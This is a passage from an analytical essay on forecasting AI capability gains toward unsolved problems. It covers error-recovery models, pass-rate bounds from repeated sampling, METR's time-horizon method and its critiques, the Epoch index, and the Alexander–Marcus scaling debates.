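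The assumption about recovery matters even more. Suppose that at each step a model on the right track goes wrong with probability e, and a model on the wrong track notices and repairs its mistake with probability r. If it starts on the right track, then:

P(on track after n steps) = r/(r + e) + e/(r + e) × (1 − r − e)^n

With e at 1% and no repair, the chance of being on track after 1,000 steps is 0.004%. With r at 10%, it is 91% and stays there however long the task goes on. With r at 0.1%, it is 9%. So a model can make many mistakes in a long task and still finish correctly, provided that its chance of repairing a mistake at each step is much higher than its chance of making one. This applies when only the final answer counts, as in reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, but not when the task includes steps that can't be undone.

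*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* explicitly assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error, which leads to its pessimistic result about long outputs. Miranda leaves open whether models recover from errors and proposes fitting both formulas to the success rates of models that work with a proof checker.

Experiments show that one error can make later errors more likely, which is worse for long tasks than if errors were independent. Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan and the knowledge they needed, so the models only had to carry out the steps. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes the tasks as looking up values in a dictionary and keeping a running sum. Models made more mistakes when their earlier mistakes were still in the context. Making the models larger did not reduce this effect, but letting them reason before each answer did.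 *LEAD* (2026) similarly argues that scaling makes single steps more accurate but does not by itself stop errors from compounding.

Software built around a model can correct much of its error. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), a system completed a Towers of Hanoi puzzle of more than a million steps by splitting it into minimal subtasks and having models vote on each one. If three independent attempts each have an error rate of 1%, a majority vote is wrong about 0.03% of the time. The puzzle suits this method because its steps are simple and easy to separate. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) also used repeated answers to make arithmetic reliable, in a chain of 196 tool calls where each call depended on the previous ones.

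LeCun could reply that a model with such a wrapper is already a redesign. In the interview, he accepted that a system can generate many candidate answers and select the best, but called this "horribly inefficient". According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he still maintained in April 2026 that language models are not the future of AI. Compounding errors are a real difficulty, but the formula limits task length only if errors cannot be repaired. Forecasters therefore need to know how often a model recovers from its errors as well as how often it makes them, and recovery is hard to measure on a task where every attempt has failed.

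### Scoring the right answer

A researcher who knows the correct answer can run it through a model and multiply the probabilities the model assigns to each of the answer's tokens. An answer of five tokens, each with a probability of 10%, has a probability of one in 100,000. Estimating that probability by sampling would take hundreds of thousands of attempts, while calculating it takes a single run.

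This works best for short answers with only one acceptable wording. A proof can be written correctly in an enormous number of ways, so the probability of any particular version is tiny even for a model that usually succeeds. If a model gives each token of a 1,000-token proof a probability of one half, the whole text has a probability of about 10^−301. The average probability per token is still informative, which is why the proxies of Patel and colleagues in the previous section use expert solutions. But it measures how well a model follows a solution it is given, not whether it can find one.

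### Sampling thousands of times

With a checker, a researcher can estimate the pass rate directly by running many attempts. If the true pass rate is p, the probability of N failures in a row is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% gives the highest pass rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or about 3/N

If a model fails all 100 attempts at a task, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 3%. If it fails all 10,000, the bound is about 0.03%. In the 50-step example, 10,000 attempts would probably yield about 50 successes from the model with a 0.90 chance of completing each step, but none from the model with a 0.80 chance. Developers also sample many times to solve tasks, but here the purpose is to find out how far a model is from solving the task.

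The bound assumes independent attempts and applies only to one model with one prompt and one set of sampling settings. A different prompt might succeed at once. The pass rate could also be anywhere below the bound, so we can't tell whether a model is improving until at least a few attempts succeed. Schaeffer and colleagues' extra test questions were useful because the small models' success rates on arithmetic were low but still high enough to measure.

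### Bringing the jump forward by fine-tuning

Snell and colleagues tried to predict a jump in task performance using only models that had not yet reached it. They found that fine-tuning on a task makes the jump appear in weaker models, and that fine-tuning on more examples makes it appear in still weaker ones. They varied the amount of fine-tuning data, measured how far the jump moved, and used the trend to estimate where it would occur with almost no data.

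They described the score of a model with pretraining loss L, fine-tuned on n examples, as a flat line followed by a rising one:

score = B + A × max(J(n) − L, 0)

J(n) = c + k × (log n)^q

B is the score before the jump, A is how steeply the score then rises, and J(n) is the loss at which the rise begins. The researchers fitted these constants, together with c, k and q, to the fine-tuned models' scores. They then set n to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gives the loss at which the jump should come without fine-tuning.

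To get enough models with little compute, the researchers used intermediate versions saved during the training of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They tested the method on MMLU, the grade-school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, CommonsenseQA, and CoLA, in which models judge whether sentences are grammatical. Stronger open models had already made the jump on all four, so the researchers could check their predictions. The predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value each time, and often much closer. In some cases, they could predict the jump from models trained with a quarter of the compute needed to reach it.

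An error of 0.1 is substantial, because with the corrected scaling-law constants, lowering a loss of 2.1 by that much takes roughly ten times the compute. A factor of four is also smaller than many steps between model generations. Still, this is one of the few methods that has produced a roughly correct numerical prediction from models that all perform at chance unaided. It needs training examples with correct answers, and the most informative subsets often contained a few hundred.

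*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) addresses the related problem of predicting when an ability will appear during a single training run. Its forecasts included uncertainty intervals, and the researchers registered the method publicly before collecting the test data. The paper describes indicators not checked this way as "weather lore, not weather forecasting". The researchers also tested the method on 18 training runs in which they had deliberately prevented the ability from developing, and it gave no false alarms. By the same calculation as for failed attempts, zero out of 18 is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 15%. Other methods for predicting jumps would benefit from such controls, because a method tested only on abilities that did appear might predict success for everything.

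### Extrapolating from the most successful prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied a safety problem with a similar structure in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A developer may test a model on a thousand prompts, see no dangerous output, and then release it to users who send billions. The researchers wanted to use the small test to predict the worst output after release.

For each prompt, they measured the probability that the model would produce the unwanted output, even when this was far too low to show up in one attempt. They then looked at how the highest probability increased with the number of prompts. Let Q(n) be the level that one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that for large n a transformed version of Q(n) lies on a straight line:

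−log(−log Q(n)) = u + v × log n

The researchers estimated u and v from the ten highest probabilities in the test. For example, suppose the best prompt in 100 succeeds once in 10^8 attempts and the best in 1,000 succeeds once in 10^6. The exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and the formula assumes it will shrink by the same fraction with each further tenfold increase in prompts. It therefore predicts a success probability of about 10^−4.5 for the best prompt in 10,000 and 10^−3.4 for the best in 100,000.

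Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their pretrained versions. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. Over a wider range of test sizes, this fell to 72%, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The forecasts outside a factor of ten must therefore have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the first method.

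The same approach could estimate whether some untried prompt would get a current model to solve T. But it extrapolates only over prompts for that model, so it does not predict whether the next generation will solve T. It also assumes that new prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones, which is false when a mathematician suggests a new line of attack.

### What remains for an open problem

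If T is an open problem, a researcher has no correct answer to score and no solved examples of T for fine-tuning. The researcher could fine-tune on related problems with known solutions, but would then have to assume that T becomes solvable at about the same point as those problems.

Forecasters can still sample a model's attempts if a checker can recognise a solution, as with a formal proof. Until an attempt succeeds, they have only an upper bound on the pass rate. The first success makes the rate measurable but also solves the problem, so the only thing left to forecast is how reliably models can repeat it.

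A mathematician can sometimes create a partial score by dividing a problem into smaller statements and counting how many a model proves. This works well for a theorem with a known proof. For an open problem, the list of statements depends on a guess about how the proof will go, and a model could prove nearly all of them even though one is false.

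## Measuring task difficulty in human working time

When nobody can measure partial progress on an unsolved task, a forecaster can still compare its difficulty with that of tasks models have solved. School examiners make a similar comparison when they rank calculus as harder than quadratic equations because most pupils who can solve quadratics fail at calculus. Each pupil's results then show how far up the ranking they have got. If the unsolved task had a position on such a scale, a forecaster would only need to predict when models will reach it.

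### One scale for models and tasks

Item-response theory, a branch of statistics that grew up around educational tests, gives each model a number for its ability and each task a number for its difficulty, both on the same scale:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

P is the pass rate, and a sets how steeply it changes with ability. When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. If a is 1, a model whose ability is two units below a task's difficulty solves it 12% of the time, and a model seven units below solves it about once in 1,100 attempts. Results on easier tasks can therefore distinguish between two models that both fail T every time.

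Researchers usually estimate all the abilities and difficulties together, from a table of which models solved which tasks. This works for the models but not for T. If every model has failed, assuming T is harder always improves the fit, so the best estimate of its difficulty is infinite, and the failures give only a lower bound. After 10,000 failures, the upper bound of 0.03% on the pass rate puts T at least 8.1 units above the model if a is 1. Ten times as many failures would raise the lower bound by only 2.3 units.

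To place T more exactly, a forecaster needs evidence about its difficulty that does not come from the models' own results. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, uses the time a human expert needs. Its formula for a task that takes a human time t is:

log(P/(1 − P)) = α − β × log2(t)

METR fits the constants α and β separately for each model. If we write h for the human time at which P is 50%, the formula becomes:

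P = 1/(1 + exp(−β × (log2 h − log2 t)))

This is the item-response formula, with log2 t as the task's difficulty and log2 h as the model's ability. Each doubling of human time adds one unit of difficulty. The time h is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is shorter, at h × 2^(−1.386/β). With an illustrative β of 0.7, a model with a 50% horizon of 10 hours has an 80% horizon of about 2.5 hours.

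### METR's procedure

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR estimates a time horizon from a set of tasks. The January 2026 version of METR's task suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, such as implementing a function or training a classifier. Each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

METR times software engineers as they attempt the tasks, typically with about four attempts per task. It takes the geometric mean of the times for only the successful attempts, so if three engineers succeeded in one, two and four hours, the task's human time would be two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR could not get valid measurements and used an expert's estimate instead.

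Each model then receives the same instructions and works on its own, usually several times per task. METR ignores how long the model takes. METR fits the logistic curve to each model's successes and failures, giving less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks. It then reads off the human times at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%, plots these horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates, and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time, which is the number of months the horizon takes to double.

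GPT-4 has a 50% horizon of about four minutes, which is closer to meaning that it can do about half of four-minute tasks than that it has an even chance on each one. When a model attempts the same task several times, it usually succeeds every time or fails every time. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of these sets of attempts had the same result every time, compared with the roughly 60% they calculated would if the runs were independent.

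The trend also has dates on its horizontal axis rather than training compute, so it combines the growth of compute with everything else that improved in the same period, including post-training and wrappers. Anyone who extends the line assumes that all of this will continue at the same overall pace.

### From the first result to November 2026

METR's researchers published the method in 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They tested twelve models released between 2019 and 2025. The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doubling about every seven months.

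The doubling time depends on which years are included in the fit. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at around 210 days over the whole history, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. METR (2026) still found a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period since 2019 when it used its larger January 2026 suite.

That same month, Ajeya Cotra used the trend to forecast the longest horizon at the end of 2026. The longest measured so far was about five hours, and growth at the long-run doubling time would bring it to somewhat less than 20. Cotra guessed 24 hours, in case progress had sped up, with an 80% chance that the figure would be below about 40. Less than two months later, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already seemed much too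 conservative.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the long-run trend underestimated the horizon by a factor of about two after less than a year. This comparison is rough because METR has since changed the task suite.

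METR had to change its task suite because models could solve nearly all of the tasks in the old one, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged. If a model solves almost every task, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. The 95% confidence interval on that length for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the old suite.

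The new suite has much longer tasks, but timing people on them takes a lot of work. Four attempts at each of ten 100-hour tasks would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of an expert's work. Even in the January suite, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours. Most of the human times in the November suite are estimates. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also added some tasks that call for judgment, on which models do worse.

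### Errors in the human times

Errors in the human times affect the doubling time less than they affect the horizons. If METR's engineers took twice as long on every task as the experts we care about, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be. The line through the horizons would have the same slope, though, because doubling every time adds the same amount to every logarithm.

METR treats each human time as exactly known, even when it comes from a few attempts or when no engineer succeeded and somebody had to estimate it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data in ways that allow for this uncertainty. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every such analysis, but the horizons themselves changed more. Taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference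 between people raised or lowered them by a factor of 2.3.

The doubling time would be wrong if the error grew or shrank with the length of the task. For example, METR may have given the hardest tasks to its best engineers, whose short times would make those tasks look easier than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this. This kind of error matters more now that most of the long tasks have estimated times, because experts may misjudge tasks that take a month differently from tasks that take an afternoon.

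Other critics doubt that the horizons apply outside METR's suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with data on how models perform in real work inside OpenAI and Google. Faisal reports that the horizons at an 80% success rate were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

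Part of this gap may come from the comparison itself, since Naam's METR figures are converted from another index and a company's internal work is messier than a task with complete instructions and an automatic scorer. But the gap is much too large to treat a horizon as a general property of a model. For an open problem in mathematics, METR's tasks, though still mostly software, may be a better guide than a company's internal work, because a proof checker also scores automatically.

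Human time can also be a poor guide to difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier METR work that found little correlation between human time and AI success in video understanding, and a 2026 study that found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematical programming problems and got usable time horizons. The paper warns that these horizons depend on the choice of human baseline and task type, and that they do not measure any mechanism in the model.

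### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks, with results from 26 models. They replaced the straight line with a curve f, which can rise at different rates but never falls:

log(P/(1 − P)) = α − β × f(log2 t)

The data determine the shape of f, which is the same for all the models. In a fuller version, the researchers also let tasks that take humans the same time differ in difficulty. They fitted both versions to some of the task families and predicted the results on the others. Both versions predicted the results better than the straight line did on all 12 measures of accuracy.

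The curve was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for a model than one that takes 3 minutes. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

This complicates extrapolation, because developers improve a model's ability, and the curve converts that ability into hours. A small gain in ability lengthens the horizon a lot where the curve is flat but barely at all where it is steep. If, beyond 30 hours, difficulty rose twice as fast with each doubling of human time, steady progress in ability would double the horizon every 7.2 months instead of every 3.6. If it rose half as fast, the horizon would double every 1.8 months.

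Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially. They found that their own estimates of ability, after rescaling, almost exactly matched METR's horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability than of human time. But the tasks they studied took at most 30 hours, and they see no reason to expect the nearly straight part of the curve to continue for longer tasks.

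Lewis (2026) objects more broadly, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, that no measure of AI capability has equal intervals the way degrees Celsius do. This undermines claims that models are improving "exponentially", since a different scale could turn the same progress into a straight line. The objection matters less for predicting only when models will reach T, because any scale will do if T has a known place on it and the trend on that scale continues.

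### A scale without human times

The research group Epoch AI doesn't use human times in its Epoch Capabilities Index. A benchmark can distinguish models only in its middle range, because bad and very bad models both score 0% and good and very good ones both score 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, therefore fit an item-response formula to many benchmarks at once, with an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. Models with middling scores on both an easy benchmark and a harder one link the two, and a chain of such links can connect GPT-3's successors with much later models that were never tested on the same benchmarks.

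Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an index score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. A single ability score therefore leaves out differences that could decide whether a model solves a particular task.

The index can show whether progress is speeding up without timing human experts. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a METR finding that Anthropic's models had advanced on the index about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. But without human times, the index can't give a difficulty for a task that every model fails. A forecaster can extend the trend to a score of 200 and still not know whether solving T requires a score of 180 or 400.

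### Extrapolating to 1,000 expert-years

METR's scale at least allows a calculation. If T would take a human H hours, the current horizon is h hours and the horizon doubles every D months, then:

months until the horizon reaches T = D × log2(H/h)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that experts have spent a combined 1,000 years working on an open problem, and that we take this as its human time. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 2 million hours. From a model horizon of 10 hours, it would take 17.6 doublings to reach that length, or about 5.3 years at 3.6 months per doubling. From METR's current figure of about 40 hours, or a working week, it would take 15.6 doublings, or about 4.7 years, so the horizon would reach 2 million hours in mid-2031.

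| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Time to reach 2 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 3.6 months | 5.3 years |
| 40 hours | 3.6 months | 4.7 years |
| 40 hours | 196 days | 8.4 years |
| 40 hours | 7 months | 9.1 years |

The forecast date depends little on the guess about how much work the problem needs. If it needed 10,000 expert-years instead of 1,000, the date would move by only one year. An error of a factor of 2.3 in the current horizon would move it by about four months. This makes the forecast look more solid than it is, because the doubling time has a much larger effect and has to stay the same for 15 more doublings. That is about as many doublings as there were between GPT-2's horizon of two seconds and today's horizon of a working week.

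Small changes in the doubling time add up over that many doublings. The horizon would reach 2 million hours in 3.3 years if each doubling took 5% less time than the one before, and in almost seven years if each took 5% longer. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic makes the shorter figure more plausible, but that finding covers only about a year.

A model may first solve a task that takes humans time T before the 50% horizon reaches T. How much earlier depends on how the pass rate falls for tasks beyond the horizon. The Project Euler paper fitted both METR's logistic curve and one in which the pass rate decays exponentially with human time, as it would if a model had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of work. Both curves ranked the models similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude.

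However, the two curves give very different pass rates far from the horizon. For a model with a horizon of 40 hours, the logistic curve with a β of 0.7 gives a pass rate of 9% on 400-hour tasks, while the exponential curve gives 0.1%. In the example of the open problem, the logistic curve implies that models would reach a pass rate of 1% on such tasks two years before they reach 50%, while the exponential curve implies a gap of ten months. Since models tend to solve a given task always or never, a pass rate of 1% might also mean that models can solve one such problem in a hundred, which may not be T.

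### Human time for an unsolved problem

The 2 million hours is the least certain number in the example, because METR defines human time as an average over successful attempts, and an open problem has none. The hours mathematicians have already spent on it measure only how long people have worked without solving it.

Those hours could at most give a lower bound on the average solving time. Suppose that every hour of expert work had the same small chance of producing a solution. The best estimate of the average would then be the total hours worked divided by the number of solutions found, which is undefined for a problem that has not been solved. By the same reasoning as for a model that has failed N times, 2 million hours without success would make an average below about 670,000 hours unlikely. There would be no upper limit, because the problem could need far more time or have no solution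 at all.

Even this bound rests on a doubtful assumption. Mathematicians repeat one another's failed approaches, and someone with the right idea can achieve more in an hour than others do in years without it. The total also includes both time spent on the problem itself and time spent on theories that turned out to help.

It is also unclear whose time should count. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years before announcing a proof in 1993, or some 14,000 hours by the reckoning above. On METR's current figures, models would reach tasks of that length in 2.5 years, compared with 4.7 years for the 2 million hours of a whole community. But Wiles began only after Ken Ribet had shown in 1986 that the theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves. A mathematician starting in 1900 would have needed far longer. The human time needed to solve an open problem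 can therefore fall from one year to the next without any change in the problem or the models.

*BRIDGE* (2026) estimates missing human times from models' results. On METR's tasks, a straight line relating its difficulty estimates to the logarithm of human time accounted for 81% of the variation. The researchers then used that line to estimate how long people would need for untimed tasks in other benchmarks. The method doesn't work for tasks that every model fails, because their estimated difficulty is again infinite or depends entirely on assumptions made beforehand.

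Even if we knew how long a task would take people, we couldn't be sure whether a model would solve it, because tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. A proof may have escaped mathematicians because it combines results from two fields and few people know both, which would be less of an obstacle for a model trained on the literature of both. An AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in the same month that METR's time horizon was about a working week, although mathematicians had been trying to prove the conjecture since 1859.

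## Comparing one model generation with the next

Forecasters without a measured scale often compare model generations instead. They note what a small model can do, ask what a much larger model of the same kind would do, and extend the comparison to the unsolved task. Scott Alexander's 2019 blog post *GPT-2 as a step toward general intelligence* is an early and unusually clear example.

GPT-2 was a weak model. Alexander's *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* (2019) discusses a battle scene that GPT-2 wrote from a *Lord of the Rings* prompt. The scene had suitable heroes and the right tone, but characters came and went for no reason, and the number of Rings changed from one to two.

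In the thought experiment, which Häggström quotes, Alexander guessed that GPT-2 would probably answer "two" to "What is one plus one?", because the question must have appeared many times in its training text. He thought it would fail to add four thousand and eight and two thousand and six, but that a very similar program with a thousand times more data and computation would succeed, because it would work out the pattern behind sums.

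The last prompt is "P != NP", and this time the program has near-infinite data and computation. "P != NP" is the conjecture that some problems have solutions that computers can quickly check but can't quickly find. The idea is that so much text would include many proofs, so a good enough predictor could predict the next step of a proof and, by repeating this, would write a proof of P != NP.

The forecast about addition was roughly right. According to *A postmortem of my predictions about GPT-3 from 21 March 2019*, GPT-3 took about a hundred times as much compute to train as GPT-2 (several thousand petaflop/s-days, compared with tens). In OpenAI's tests, GPT-3 got about a quarter of four-digit additions right. GPT-4, which by outside estimates used several thousand times as much compute as GPT-2, rarely gets them wrong.

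### Four premises

To get from sums to P versus NP, the argument needs four premises:

- Each generation brings a jump in ability comparable to the last one.
- The target lies on the same scale as the tasks that earlier models learned, only further along.
- Training rewards the skill that the target requires.
- A prompt gets the model to use that skill.

Even if all four are true, the thought experiment gives no date, because nobody knows when a developer will have near-infinite resources. nost had doubts about larger models for the same reason. A noticeable gain in intelligence might take one more order of magnitude of compute or a hundred. The abilities people care about might even depend on the last small reduction in loss, which a test set of ordinary size could not detect.

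The scaling law shows why "comparable jump" is ambiguous. With the corrected constants, each hundredfold increase in compute removes about 56% of the remaining gap between the loss and E. If the gap starts at 0.40, three such increases lower the loss by 0.22, then 0.10, then 0.04. Each increase removes the same fraction of the remaining gap but lowers the loss by a smaller amount, and we can't tell from the law whether the fraction or the amount determines the gain in ability.

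### Prompts that one model failed and the next passed

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued against generational jumps but supplied some evidence on them. His January 2020 article in The Gradient, *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, included simple prompts that GPT-2 had completed absurdly. When a prompt described putting two trophies on a table and adding another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. Marcus later co-wrote a similar article about GPT-3.

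In *My Bet* (2022), Alexander tried the same prompts on a newer version of GPT-3. The newer version passed between five and seven of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly the answers are marked, and four and a half of six that the original GPT-3 had failed. Alexander also tried similar questions on the topics of the GPT-2 prompts, to check that OpenAI had not just trained the model on Marcus's examples.

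These results overstate the improvement somewhat, because Marcus had selected failures. If a model passes 30% of such prompts and a critic collects nine that it failed, the same model will pass two or three of them on a second attempt. The post reports no second attempts by the older models. It also attributes the improvement to size, although Marcus identified the newer model as InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. That extra training may explain much of the improvement over the original GPT-3.

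In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus accepted that the chance of a correct answer on any given example had risen, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but he thought the underlying problem was that the models still had no cognitive model of the world. He offered to bet that within a day of getting access to GPT-4, he and a colleague would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Alexander declined the bet in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he had never expected GPT-4 to be free of errors.

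Such a bet would have settled little, because a model that answers 99% of prompts correctly still fails about ten in every thousand, and a persistent critic can find those failures. Passing old prompts is not conclusive either, as Alexander admitted. A programmer could fix each complaint about ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, without bringing it any closer to human intelligence. Still, GPT-4 solved 15 problems that Marcus had used to show GPT-3's failures, so specific failures were again a poor guide to what the next model could not do.

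Alexander did make a bet about image models with a reader called Vitor. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 often mixed up the elements of a scene. Alexander expected a few months of research to fix this, while Vitor thought it would require something close to general intelligence. They gave it three years. Alexander first claimed victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, but this was premature, and he did not claim it again until 2025, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. He was right that research would fix the problem, but it took longer than he expected.

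For his wider argument, Alexander imagined a benchmark of every reasoning problem one might ask a human. If GPT-2 solved 20% and GPT-3 solved 40%, he asked, why shouldn't some later GPT solve them all? This is a good reply to anyone who takes GPT-3's failures as proof that scaling will stop working, but it is much weaker as a forecast, because two scores do not show where performance will level off. The benchmark also contains only problems that humans can solve. When Alexander put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, the child got 73% right, compared with GPT-3's 63%. The rate at which models overcame failures on such questions is therefore weak evidence about whether they will solve open problems in mathematics.

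Alexander gave a 66% chance that by 2030 a language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, but only a 40% chance that human-level AI would need no further paradigm shift. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus answered "Probably so". They may never agree on who was right, because they could dispute whether the models that now reason at length count as a paradigm shift. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* describes these models as still based on language models, "just with a bunch of extra reinforcement learning".

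### Extrapolating the rate of progress

Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to replace such impressions with rates. In 2023, after GPT-4 had surprised many people, Steinhardt distinguished two ways of forecasting. A zeroth-order forecast starts from today's best model and adds whatever improvements feel reasonable. A first-order forecast measures how fast performance has been improving and extends that rate, with adjustments for likely slowdowns or speed-ups. If S is a score and t is time:

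zeroth-order: S(t + d) ≈ S(t), plus a little

first-order: S(t + d) ≈ S(t) + d × (recent change in S per year)

When Google's Minerva model reached 50% on a benchmark of competition mathematics, scores had risen by more than 30 points in a year. A forecaster who considered only how weak 50% looked would miss how quickly scores were approaching the maximum.

Steinhardt used this approach to describe GPT-2030, a hypothetical language model in 2030. It would be better than most professional mathematicians at proving well-posed theorems, superhuman at coding and hacking, and able to work for the equivalent of several human days before someone had to reset or redirect it. Steinhardt also estimated how much work a model could do if it ran on the compute used to train it. GPT-3 could have processed about 9 × 10^11 tokens, which is about 3,400 years of human thought at 1.33 tokens per word and 380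 words per minute. For GPT-2030, the estimate was 1.8 million years, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million.

Some of these predictions came true early. AI systems solved famous open problems in 2026, and METR's time horizon had reached a working week by November of that year. The median Metaculus forecast, which Steinhardt cited, was that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2028, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported gold-medal scores in July 2025. Extrapolating the rate of progress gave better forecasts than intuition did, but the forecasts for mathematics were still too slow.

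However, the first-order formula does not work for a task that every model fails. S and its recent change are both zero, so the formula predicts zero for every later generation. Steinhardt avoided this by extrapolating scores on neighbouring tasks and then judging what a model with those scores could do. The formula does not help with that judgment, which is the difficult part.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, measured the jumps by their inputs in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. The method is to count orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, in effective compute:

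effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how much less compute a newer training method needs for the same result. Gains in compute and algorithmic efficiency multiply, so their orders of magnitude add. Aschenbrenner estimated that each was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year. He separately counted gains from "unhobbling", which means removing obstacles to using a model's abilities, for example by giving it tools. He estimated that the combined increase in compute and algorithmic efficiency from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude, and that models went from the level of a preschooler to that of a bright high-school student. He expected another three to six orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, which he thought made it plausible that models could then do the work of an AI researcher.

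That forecast still has a year to run, and the longer software tasks that models now finish are broadly in line with it. But the count is hard to use for predicting a particular task, because the top of its range is a thousand times the bottom. The step from preschooler to high-school student also has no units, so nobody can calculate what another step of the same size would include.

A model's inputs, such as its size, are generally easier to forecast than its abilities. According to the GPT-3 postmortem, its writer guessed in 2019 that the model would have between 100 billion and a trillion parameters, and it had 175 billion. The writer also expected it to produce pictures from text, which it could not do.

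### From sums to proofs

Alexander's example of addition works because there is a short general method to learn. Memorizing the sums of all 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers would take a huge table, but the method taught in schools needs only the sums of single digits and a rule for carrying. Gwern argues in *Scaling hypothesis* that small networks trained on little data learn superficial patterns or memorize, and that problems force networks into real learning when they are hard and varied enough. On this account, a larger model can go from failing at sums to adding numbers it has never seen.

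Finding proofs differs from addition because there may be no fast general method for it. A computer can quickly check a fully written-out formal proof. If P equals NP, there is also a fast general method for finding a proof of a given length whenever one exists. If P does not equal NP, no method can do this quickly in every case. So if the statement in Alexander's prompt is true, a model cannot learn to find proofs the way it learns to add.

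The target may still be reachable. Mathematicians also lack such a general method, and they find proofs by combining known techniques with good guesses about what to try. But progress then depends on which techniques a particular theorem needs, and that remains uncertain even after success on many other theorems. As with any open problem, the statement may also have no proof.

### The limits of human text

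Wei (2024), in *Intuitions on Language Models*, describes next-word prediction as "extreme multi-task learning". A model needs geography to continue "The capital of Azerbaijan is", and it needs to judge sentiment to predict whether a reviewer who was on the edge of their seat called the film good or bad. Text contains millions of such tasks, including predicting commas and guessing words that may be unpredictable. This supports the premise that training rewards useful skills, but gives no reason to think it rewards rare skills much.

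Pinker, in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more examples ...*, conceded that GPT-3 had refuted his intuitions about what a very large network could do. But he argued that GPT-3 was designed to extrapolate text, whereas people mainly use language to express their intentions and recognise those of others. A similar doubt applies to proofs. If people wrote all the training text, and no one has proved P != NP, there seems to be no reason for a model that imitates the text to become better than its writers.

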